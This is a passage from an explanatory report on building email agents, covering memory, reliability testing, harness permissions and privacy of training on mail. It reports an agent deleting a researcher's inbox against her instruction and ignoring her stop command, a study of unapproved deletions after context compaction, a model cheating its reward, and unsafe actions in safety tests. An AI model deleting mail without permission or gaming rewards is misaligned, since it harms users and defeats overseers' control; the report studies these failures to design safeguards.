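A memory can also be out of date, contradict another memory, or not apply under the present conditions, and *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes these three cases. Suppose the manager's rules say to copy invoices to her accountant, and a later email mentions that he has left. The agent has to connect the two, although nobody told it to change the rule. *STALE* (2026) tested 400 conflicts of this kind and found that a model may recognise that a memory is out of date and still not act on the new information. Requests that take the old information for granted, such as "Copy in the accountant as usual", are particularly likely to mislead it. Checking for conflicts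 when a new memory is saved, instead of when the agent needs it, improved results substantially.

### Learning a task from experience

Memory can store solutions as well as preferences. Tablan and colleagues tested their company's memory system on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule such as "when this happens, do that". When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its rate without memory. When the agent saw the correct steps after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times its rate without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved with corrections, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

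However, the agent attempted each task four times, and after a failure it could see the correct steps before trying again. This setup is a good model of an invoice that arrives every month with the same problem, but the results are weaker evidence that the agent would handle a new problem better.

*Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, in which an agent recommended ten different kinds of product to the same simulated customer, who commented on each choice. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could all look back at the earlier conversations, but none made better recommendations as the conversations accumulated. When the researchers ran each conversation five times and kept a run with good questions, GPT-5.4's later recommendations improved and it needed fewer questions. It could use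 what it had learned about the customer, but did not reliably ask the questions that would reveal the customer's preferences.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared memory and training directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a small Qwen model 109 tasks in four settings, including a code project and a set of everyday apps, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of past attempts in its instructions raised this to 49.4%, more than any method that only trained the weights. Also training the weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 51.6%.

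Memory therefore accounted for most of the improvement. With past attempts to consult, the model saved time by looking up less, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its work. GRPO helped restore those checks while keeping most of the time saved. An email agent that remembers a supplier's address from last month might likewise stop checking who is in the current thread. The rewards in this experiment came from automatic graders, so the results show that training can help but don't test training on users' reactions.

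### Turning hints into weights

*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between notes and reinforcement learning, in which people write the notes and training makes them unnecessary. The researchers give a model written hints about its tools and tasks and record its attempts. They then train a copy, which doesn't see most of the hints, to give each token the same probability as the original did. Next, they look for recurring mistakes in the copy's own attempts and write a hint for each. Another model finds the steps where each mistake occurs, and the researchers use the hints to correct those steps, much as Cursor uses written corrections for its coding agent.

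The researchers tried this on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks that involve email, calendars, documents and spreadsheets. They used Llama-3.1-70B:

| Hints in the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only those for the current kind of task | 89.1% |
| Those for all kinds of task | 81.3% |
| None, after one round of training | 82.8% |
| None, after three rounds of training | 90.3% |

The first two rows show another limit of memory, since the model did worse when it had to find the relevant advice among everything else. After training, it needed less than a tenth as much input text. The second and third rounds took only 24 hints. Alakuijala and colleagues wrote these themselves, however, and acknowledge that such supervision may be hard to scale. Training suits advice that every user needs, but a manager could no longer remove a hint by deleting it from a list.

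### Dividing the work

Suppose the manager makes four corrections while the agent deals with the lamp invoice. They belong in different places:

| Her correction | Where it should go |
|---|---|
| She deletes the greeting and the exclamation marks | Her own memory, as a rule for emails to suppliers |
| "I agreed to the extra four by phone" | A note on this order, which expires once she has paid |
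| She removes a customer whom "reply all" had copied in | Practice tasks for the shared model |
| "Never email anyone outside the firm without asking me" | A permission in the harness |

Her taste in greetings suits memory because it is short and concerns only her, and she can fix a mistake in a few seconds. The correction about the stray customer is harder to turn into a useful rule. The software might write "Don't copy in this customer", which would be wrong as soon as she needed to email him about his own order. "Check the recipients before sending" is better advice, but it doesn't explain how. The agent has to look at each address, work out why that person is in the thread, and decide whether they should see this particular reply. It also has to do this for a new user, before it has any notes in memory, because a note added after the first misdirected email comes too late to prevent it.

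A developer can train this habit in copied mailboxes. The extra person shouldn't see the reply in some threads but would need it in others, so that the agent doesn't learn to always drop people. The developer learns from the manager's correction that such threads are worth building, but never has to train the model on her email.

The developer can then test whether the division works by deleting all the manager's notes. The agent's replies to suppliers may become long and cheerful again, but they should still go to the right people.

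## How can developers tell whether an email agent is reliable enough to act?

An agent that addresses a dozen test replies correctly may still send the next one to the wrong customer. Before letting it send or delete mail without asking, a developer needs to know how often it finishes the job, how consistently it does so, and how much harm it does when it fails. Tests in copied mailboxes can measure the first two. Serious mistakes are harder to measure because an agent may make one only once in several hundred tasks, sometimes only in conditions the tests left out.

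### Microsoft's test for email agents

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Microsoft researchers built for email agents. It has 206 scenarios, set in an invented mailbox whose themes come from Enron's mail. The researchers chose the topics partly by counting what people had asked a working prototype to do. The agents had 46 tools for messages, calendars, contacts, to-do lists, folders and filters. In one scenario, the agent has to create a folder with three subfolders, search for messages about three projects, and move each message to the right place.

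A program runs 258 checks on the agent's answer and the final state of the mailbox, such as whether a folder exists. A language model also applies 211 written checklists to the answer and a shortened record of the tool calls. Where a scenario has both kinds of check, each kind counts for half the score. The agent passes if it scores at least 0.5 and meets every critical requirement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the eight models, passing 33.5% of the scenarios, even though 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. GPT-5 came last with 20.9%, and it failed 71 scenarios without using a single tool. Sonnet's results varied widely between kinds of task:

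| Kind of task | Scenarios Sonnet 4.5 passed |
|---|---|
| Organising folders | 8 of 9 |
| Setting up filters | 8 of 10 |
| Writing messages | 11 of 15 |
| Reading messages | 14 of 39 |
| Coordinating several steps | 3 of 17 |
| Changing the calendar | 2 of 12 |

An agent can take many actions without completing its task. In one failed test, Sonnet had to sort unread mail, starting with automated messages, then important ones, then the rest. It made 29 tool calls, created the same three folders twice, and was still fetching messages when it reached the 15-round limit. All six of the program's checks passed, and only the language model's evaluation showed that the agent hadn't finished. The test may have contributed to the failure, because the mailbox didn't consistently show the agent's changes when the agent reread the messages.

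The 33.5% is a rough figure for other reasons too. Each model attempted each scenario only once. In 54 scenarios, the agents lacked a tool they needed or had the wrong user's mailbox. Sonnet passed 48.1% of these but only 28.3% of the others, and an agent shouldn't do better when it lacks the tools for a task. The most likely explanation is lenient grading, since the language model alone graded 43% of the 54 scenarios but only 13% of the rest. Singh and colleagues have not compared its grades with experts' grades. It also ran on the same endpoint as GPT-5, so GPT-5 may have graded its own work.

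EmailBench's mailbox held only 65 messages. The agents couldn't ask the user anything, so the test can't show whether an agent would check with the office manager before disputing the four extra lamps. It also included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so its results aren't a good guide to what Muse, dots or Duet can do.

A newer test, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes some recent models but sets a different task. Ten models watched events in simulated email, calendar, chat and payment apps and decided whether to help without being asked. Twenty people judged 8,000 of the responses. They accepted 72.9% of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.8% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. In 61% of the rejected responses, the agent had acted too early or gone too far. One small model, Qwen3.8-27B, never stayed silent when it should have helped, but people accepted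 only 55% of its responses.

### Succeeding every time

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At 95% per step, the chance is only 36%. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that such a system "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow." To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without a mistake, an agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

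This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the attempt and that mistakes are independent of each other. But an agent can often recover from a bad search. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) also points out that mistakes tend to cluster, because a confused agent usually stays confused. With the same average error rate per step, clustering leaves more attempts free of mistakes, but the remaining attempts contain more mistakes each.

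The effect of task length also depends on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on tasks that would take a person anywhere from a few minutes to more than two hours. On software tasks, the share of the work that agents completed fell from 90% for the shortest tasks to 44% for the longest. On document-processing tasks, it fell only from 74% to 71%.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at the same task each time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Three agents with the same 90% average can have very different results:

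| How the agent succeeds | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always on 90% of tasks, never on the other 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |

The 58% is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸ (about 0.17). If an agent always fails at the same tasks, a developer can identify those tasks and have the agent leave them to the user, but if it might fail at any task, the user has to check everything.

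Programmers often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works, but the office manager can't do that with emails already sent to her supplier.

To estimate pass^k for a task, a developer runs it *n* times and counts the successes, *c*:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

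C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. An estimate from one task is very rough, so developers average the estimates from many tasks. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, the formula assumes that earlier runs don't change the conditions for later ones. Developers therefore have to restore the mailbox after every run.

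In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Current models are far more capable, but the gap remains. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, had models complete audit spreadsheets for invented companies, which involves comparing records much as the lamp invoice does. Each model attempted 45 tasks eight times:

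| Model | One attempt | All eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |

A spreadsheet had to pass every one of about ten checks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 score almost the same on a single attempt but are 13 points apart over eight attempts, a difference that would matter a lot to a firm that sends the agent similar work every week.

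*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better at judging their own chances of success, but they still often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, although most handled tool failures well.

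*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. When OpenAI's Luna model was replaced with the stronger Sol, the share of cases that the agents solved at least once in three runs rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share that they solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the improvement was mainly in consistency. The result covers only one kind of task, with three runs per case, but it suggests that inconsistency isn't a permanent feature of these models. Developers have to measure consistency again for each new model, on tasks like those of their users.

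Inconsistency can also serve as a warning. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents were right 90.2% of the time on tasks where they used much the same tools in the same order on every run, and 61.2% where the order varied. Comparing runs doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a harness could have the agent work through a request several times on a copy of the mailbox and check with the user when the attempts differ. This wouldn't help with the lamp invoice, because an agent that doesn't know about the phone call may well dispute the four extra lamps every time.

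### How many tasks does it take to find a rare mistake?

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in which most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An average failure rate would count a clumsy greeting and a leaked contract equally, so developers have to count serious mistakes separately.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in mock versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. In its safety tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that does something harmful, such as forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails, can score as low as −1. With the most helpful instructions, agents completed 39% to 64% of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 33% of safety tasks. The models that completed the most tasks were not consistently the safest. Because the safety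 tasks are designed to provoke mistakes, unsafe actions are probably much rarer in everyday email, which makes their rate harder to measure.

Suppose the current version of an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, and a developer hopes that a new version has halved this to 0.5%. The number of tasks needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

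Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For error rates of 0.01 and 0.005, *n* is about 4,700 tasks per version. If both rates were ten times lower, *n* would be about 47,000.

A test the size of EmailBench is far too small to show that an agent is reliable enough to act. An agent with a 1% rate of serious mistakes has a 13% chance of completing 206 tasks without making one, and an agent with half that rate has a 36% chance. Running every scenario 23 times would produce more than 4,700 attempts and could show that an agent sometimes mishandles a known situation, but it wouldn't test any situation that nobody thought to include in the original 206.

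A perfect record doesn't prove that an agent is reliable. If an agent completes *n* varied tasks without a serious mistake, the developer can be about 95% confident only that its true rate of serious mistakes is below 3/*n*. After 100 such tasks, the rate could still be about 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake.

If 10,000 people each give an agent one task a day, real use provides enough tasks for the comparison in a day. Recognising the serious mistakes is harder. At five minutes each, reviewing 9,400 tasks would take nearly 800 hours. A developer can reduce this by reviewing only the tasks that led to a complaint or an undo, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many mistakes users missed.

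### Testing on real requests before the agent can act

If both versions acted freely during this comparison, the old version would make 47 serious mistakes and the new one 23 or 24, for a total of about 70. Developers therefore need ways to test an agent on real requests before its mistakes can affect anyone.

**Replaying logged tasks.** The developer restores a copy of a mailbox to the moment of an earlier request, disconnects the send tool so that no real email goes out, and gives the task to the new version of the agent. Thousands of these tasks can run overnight, and any task that an earlier version got wrong becomes a permanent test. Scores from before a release can predict what happens after it, as Meta found when its reward model correctly ranked three chatbots by the hearts they would receive. But a log contains only what happened the first time. If the new version asks the manager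 about the lamps and the old one didn't, her answer isn't in the log. A simulated manager has to answer instead, and simulated users tend to be too helpful.

In a test often called shadow mode, the agent reads new mail as it arrives and drafts replies without sending them or showing them to the user. The developer then compares the drafts with what the user sends. This keeps the test up to date as people's mail changes, and the agent's mistakes do no harm. In the lamp case, the agent's draft would dispute the bill while the manager's own email accepted it, so a reviewer would know to look more closely. But many differences are only matters of taste, and the manager may have changed her mind for reasons that don't appear in the mailbox. Shadow mode also can't show how she would react to the agent's draft or what the supplier would reply.

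**Developers can release the agent in stages.** They give it to their own staff first, then perhaps to 1% of users, then to 10%, and move on only if the results are good enough. Each stage covers more tasks than the last, so it can reveal rarer mistakes. Shopify found weaknesses in its workflow agent by testing it on 1% of its traffic. Developers can also expand the agent's permissions in stages, from drafting replies, to sending them with approval, to sending routine ones without approval.

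*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing, and doing more runs where mistakes would do more harm. It also keeps the measures separate, so that an agent that leaks a document can't make up for it by being fast and polite. A limit set in advance is harder to dismiss than a tester's doubts. OpenAI, for example, overrode its testers' doubts when it released its flattering GPT-4o update.

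Rabanser and colleagues would raise the minimum reliability required of an agent as it gains independence. They think an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but would be unacceptable working on its own.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

Even a long run of successes in a test mailbox is poor evidence of reliability if the real mailbox differs in an important way. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting her messages anyway. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that she used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on,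 so she ran to the Mac mini to shut it down.

Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue had tried the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, and called trusting it with her real one a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) explains in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that her real inbox was too large for the safeguards that had worked in the trial. By Yue's account, the history became so long that the software condensed it into a summary (compaction), which left out her instruction to wait. More weeks with the test inbox would probably not have revealed this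 problem, because its history never grew long enough to need condensing.

Only Yue's account supports this explanation of her case, but an experiment published in August shows that it is plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they gave permission. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software condensed it with the same instructions that OpenClaw had used. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. They ran 100 sessions:

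| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before the history was condensed | 0 of 100 |
| Afterwards | 30 of 100 |
| Afterwards, with the rule repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing, so losing the rule made deletion much more likely. When the rule was repeated right after the summary, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions.

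Wang and colleagues then tested several ways of condensing histories, with a range of rules and tasks. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the rules. The share depended heavily on the length of the history. In one set of tool-using sessions, the best summaries kept about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens, and fewer as the history grew. To fix this, the researchers use a separate program to collect the user's standing rules and attach them to each summary, which kept more than 90% of them.

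Cursor trains its coding model to write better summaries by rewarding the final result, and an email developer could do the same. The practice tasks would need long histories with an early prohibition that still matters after the history is summarized. Otherwise, a summary that drops the rule would still earn the full reward. But neither better summaries nor a separate list of rules is reliable enough for "never delete without asking", since losing that rule even a few per cent of the time would affect many people in a product with millions of users.

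### Permissions, confirmation and undo

If the harness enforces the rule, the model doesn't need to retain it. The harness should also have a stop button, usable from the user's phone, that ends the loop and cancels any waiting actions, whatever the model is doing. A message telling the agent to stop works only if the model follows it.

The strictness of a permission should depend on how easily the user can reverse the action. For the office manager, sensible rules might be:

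| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Rule in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search | The mailbox stays the same | Allow |
| Write a draft | She deletes it | Allow |
| Archive a message | She can move it back if she notices | Allow, and list the changes each day |
| Delete a message | She can recover it from the bin for a time | Use the bin only, and ask before deleting more than five |
| Email a colleague | The agent can send a correction | Wait ten minutes before sending, so that she can cancel |
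| Email someone outside the firm | Nobody can take it back | Show her the recipients and the exact text first |

The limit on deletions would have stopped Yue's agent after five messages, and all five would still have been in the bin. A delay before sending matters little when the supplier takes three days to answer, and it gives the manager a real chance to undo the agent's action. She can only undo a mistake she notices, so the daily list is as important as the undo button.

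Permissions should also depend on what an action does to the mail. Li and colleagues tested OpenClaw with a harness that allowed only six kinds of shell command (typed instructions to the computer) and required approval for anything else. The five models that did best on ordinary tasks still acted unsafely in 7% to 23% of the safety tasks. A command that reaches the mail service can often delete messages as well as read them, so a list of permitted commands is too coarse. Mail from strangers can contain instructions meant to take control of the agent, so nothing written in an email should be able to change the agent's permissions.

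Pei and colleagues sort actions into four levels: observing, alerting the user, preparing something, and carrying it out. These levels can also serve as permissions, with an agent starting near the lowest and moving up separately for each kind of mail. Some users already work this way. In TechRadar's *'I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went'*, the writer had ChatGPT watch his inbox and interrupt him only about messages that required something of him, with a draft ready. Anthropic enabled Claude to send and reply to email in Gmail in August 2026. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) and *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (Hawkins, 2026) both advise against letting Claude send mail without the user's oversight.

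Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Suppose the manager misses 40% of serious mistakes, roughly the share of faulty drafts that doctors sent unedited in the simulation. If 1% of the agent's drafts contain a serious mistake, about 0.4% of the emails she approves will contain one. She will probably miss more if she also has to approve the archiving of every newsletter. The harness should therefore require confirmation only for actions that matter, and highlight anything unusual about them, such as a recipient who has never been in the thread. Her approval should cover only the text and recipients she saw, so that the agent can't change either afterwards.

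### What the developer loses when approvals stop

If an agent asks before sending every email, the manager gives the developer a label for each one when she approves, edits or rejects it. Once the agent sends routine mail without asking, most of the labels for that mail disappear, and the developer hears only about mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. An agent given more freedom is therefore harder to check, and a later update could make it worse without anyone realising.

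The remaining labels can also be misleading. Suppose half of the manager's mail is routine, with serious mistakes in 0.2% of drafts, and half is difficult, with serious mistakes in 3%. While she reviews everything, the average is 1.6%. If she then lets the agent send routine replies alone, the average for the drafts she still reviews rises to 3%. The agent seems almost twice as bad, although it hasn't changed. A developer should therefore compare versions of the agent on the same kind of mail.

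One solution is to keep asking for approval on a small random share of routine mail. If the harness holds back 2% of these emails, 235,000 emails will produce about 4,700 labels, enough for one of the two versions in the comparison between 1% and 0.5%. The emails have to be chosen at random, because an agent that decides when to ask won't ask about the mistakes it makes confidently. Users should also know about the checks in advance, or they may mistake a held email for a fault.

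A popular product could send that many routine emails in a day. A firm with one office manager and twenty supplier invoices a month would take centuries, so it has to rely on the developer's figures for how often rare mistakes happen and limit the damage through the permissions it gives the agent.

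## Whose mail may be used for training?

A model learns little from an approval or a rejection alone. To learn from the office manager's correction about the four extra lamps, a developer also needs the draft she corrected and the thread it answered. That thread includes a message from the supplier's clerk, an invoice with bank details, and the address of a customer whom a colleague had copied in. The manager can agree to share her own words, but the clerk and the customer haven't agreed to anything and probably don't know that she uses an agent.

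The most useful feedback on email is the hardest to collect, because a correction to an email is hard to understand without other people's mail. Feedback on a chatbot's joke, such as a thumbs-up, usually involves only the user.

The law doesn't always require their consent. When a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact, Google processes that contact's personal data too. In Europe, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google justifies this by the "legitimate interests" of Google, its users and the public. European law may give the clerk a right to object, but she would first have to find out that her email was in the manager's chat. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, told PolitiFact that people in the United States have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training.

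Under Meta's rule for private messages, one person in a chat can make everyone's messages available for training without the others' agreement. The company does not train on these messages unless "you or someone in the chat" shares them with its AI, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), which it clarified on this point in March 2026.

### Reading mail and training on it

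An agent has to read an email thread to answer it, but this doesn't change the model's weights. If the model is later trained on the thread, its weights change for every user, and it may repeat passages from the thread to strangers, as models sometimes do with their training data.

A company can therefore read a lot of mail without training on any of it. Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) makes this distinction for Gmail's Gemini features, which read messages for "isolated tasks" such as summarising a long email. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* also treats personalising an answer and training the model as separate uses of data.

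A user can limit Meta's agent Muse to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Setting these limits controls what the agent may do with a mailbox, but does not determine what Meta may learn from the result.

### The providers' terms in late 2026

For personal accounts, the rules depend on how a piece of text reached the assistant. Google and Microsoft publish theirs in privacy notices and help pages, as do OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for their products. The table shows what each company may use to train its general models:

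| Assistant | Connected mail | Ordinary chats | Chats the user rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Summaries and excerpts, but not the inbox directly | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Yes, even with Keep Activity off |
| Microsoft Copilot | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT | Only in the cases described below | Yes, if "Improve the model for everyone" is on | Yes |
| Claude | Only if copied into the chat | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes |

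Google's exception for summaries may cover entire emails. In help pages quoted by PC Gamer, the company says that Gemini draws summaries, excerpts and inferences from a user's emails to answer questions, and that Google trains its models on these. The help page for AI Mode in Search, which can also connect to Gmail, adds that if an email is brief or especially relevant, the summary "may just be the email". An email as short as "The extra four are fine, thanks" could therefore be included whole. Google tries to filter out or obscure personal details before training, according to its *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*.

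Users can't connect Gmail to the Gemini app without turning on Keep Activity, the setting that permits training. The Gemini features inside Gmail don't require it, and Google doesn't train generative models on the mail they process. So if a manager asks for a summary of an email thread with a clerk, the clerk's words might be added to a training set if the manager uses the Gemini app, but not if the manager uses the features inside Gmail.

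OpenAI does not train its general models directly on connected Gmail, with three exceptions: conversations the user submits as feedback, text the user pastes or uploads, and anything "included in ChatGPT's response". The last exception matters most for an email agent, because its responses consist largely of information from other people's mail. A draft that begins "Your invoice bills us for 44 lamps at the new price" contains the main point of the supplier's message. If the user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI won't use such text even when it appears in a conversation.

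When a Claude user permits training, Anthropic excludes the raw content that Claude fetches through connectors, unless someone copies it into the conversation. It includes data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. A message that Claude reads on a webmail page may therefore get less protection than the same message fetched through a connector.

Microsoft has the strictest terms. It promises not to train foundation models (the large general models its products run on) on prompts, responses or files from the Copilot app it released on August 18, 2026, or from Copilot in the home versions of Outlook and Word. For people who still have the older app, the terms let Microsoft train on their chats unless they opt out, but not on the contents of their email.

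Meta trains on people's conversations with Meta AI. It promises on a help page for its AI glasses that it never trains its models on data from a connected calendar. Users have also been able to connect email to Meta AI since July 2026, but Meta doesn't mention email in that promise.

Business accounts get more protection. By default, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train general models on business customers' data. Google also requires permission for any human review or training outside the customer's own domain. If the manager's firm pays for a business account, her correction about the lamps will probably never reach a training set.

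### What comes along with a rating

Suppose the manager has a personal Claude account. In one conversation she asks about the invoice, pastes in a complaint from an employee, and gets help with a reply. Then she gives the reply a thumbs-down because the greeting is too cheerful. Anthropic stores the whole conversation, including the employee's complaint, for up to five years and may train on it. It first removes the link to her user ID, but this doesn't remove the names in the text.

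If a user sends feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google collects the conversation and the rest of the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including any uploads and data from connected apps. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years. The manager might have turned the setting off to avoid this kind of review and storage.

Anthropic may also train on a business user's chats after the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it lets the owner of a company's plan switch off the rating buttons. A careful employer has good reason to do this, and Anthropic then gets no ratings from that company.

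Microsoft may use ratings to improve Copilot, but not to train its foundation models. For example, its staff could read a complaint about greetings and change Copilot's instructions. So for those models, Microsoft has ruled out the method the strong claim calls for, but it can still do much of what the weak claim requires.

### Enron and the archives of failed companies

Developers who can't use their customers' mail have looked elsewhere. The best-known collection is Enron's email, which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published in 2003 while investigating whether the company had manipulated energy prices. The version that researchers mostly use covers about 150 people, many of them senior managers, and includes family news as well as business. Its maintainers later deleted some messages at the request of people affected.

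Researchers still depend on this archive more than twenty years later. OpenPipe trained ART·E on it, and Microsoft's EmailBench based the themes of its invented mailbox on it. But Enron's staff traded energy, and they wrote these emails before smartphones, shared online documents and billing portals changed what office mail contains.

A newer source is the mail of companies that have closed. In April 2026 Forbes reported on SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down and sells their records to AI developers. One client, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets from the work-tracking program Jira for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to the extract in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. Its former chief executive, Shanna Johnson, told Forbes that the money helped her pay the company's last bills and that she liked the idea of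 the data living on.

Most companies got less. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* reports that the companies' founders recovered more than $1 million in total. If the total was not much higher, most of the deals must have been close to $10,000.

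Buyers want these records to build practice offices. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock holding company for agents to train in, told Forbes that developers need the "noise" of real workplaces to test models accurately. Landymore asks whether a business that failed is a good model for one that should succeed. The failure hardly matters for checking invoices, since suppliers send corrected bills to failing companies too.

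The privacy objection is harder to answer. The people in an archive include the customers and suppliers who wrote to the company, and the seller can hardly ask them all for permission. "It's not generic data. It's identifiable people," Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes. His organisation has also written to the Senate Commerce Committee to urge more Federal Trade Commission oversight of AI businesses.

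SimpleClosure aims to remove all personally identifiable information. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, acknowledged that this is technically difficult, which is why parts of the sales platform were still in beta in April. Bobby Samuels, head of the data seller Protege, warned that if anonymisation goes wrong, buyers could see what individual people did, and the details could leak into a model's output.

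Email is especially hard to anonymise without making it less useful for training. If the software replaces the lamp order's number with a different code in each message, an agent can no longer match the invoice to the order. If it uses the same code throughout, the agent can match them, but a former colleague could also follow the code from message to message and work out who approved the extra lamps. Removing the clerk's name doesn't help much if only one clerk dealt with that supplier.

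Even a perfectly anonymised archive doesn't show how the people who wrote the mail would have reacted to an agent's draft. A developer can build tasks from cielo24's mail, but has to get corrections like the manager's elsewhere.

### Training without collecting the mail

One alternative is to leave the mail where it is. In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on local data and sends back only the changes to its weights. A server averages the changes, giving more weight to devices with more examples. Suppose three offices have 100, 300 and 600 corrected drafts, and their copies change one particular weight by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The shared model's weight then changes by:

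0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × (−0.01) + 0.6 × 0.03 = +0.017

Google has trained suggestions for its phone keyboard this way, but an email agent's model is much bigger. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than a phone's memory can hold, and training needs several times that much. A device could train a small add-on instead, but that limits what the model can learn. Changes to the weights can also reveal some of the text behind them, so a careful developer combines many users' changes before anyone can inspect them and adds random noise, which slows learning.

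The greatest loss is that developers can't read the agent's attempts. OpenPipe caught its headline-writing model cheating only by reading its output. If an email agent learned to cheat in a similar way on thousands of private devices, its developer would see only the rising reward.

**Sharing only totals** is simpler. Google already improves its spam filter, spelling checker and autocomplete with anonymised or aggregated signals, such as whether people accept a suggested spelling, according to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. A developer can even make each individual report deniable. Suppose the question is whether a user corrected the recipients of a draft today. The user's software reports the truth half the time, and otherwise reports "yes" or "no" at random. If *p* is the true share of users who made a correction, the share of "yes"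 reports will be about:

0.5p + 0.25

If 27% of reports are "yes", *p* is about 4%. No single "yes" proves anything about the person who sent it. But with 10,000 users, the estimate could easily be off by almost 2 percentage points, so it is useless for rare mistakes. To measure a mistake that affects 0.1% of users, even to within 0.1 points, the developer would need about three million users. The total also leaves out why users made corrections, so nobody would learn that "reply all" had copied in a customer.

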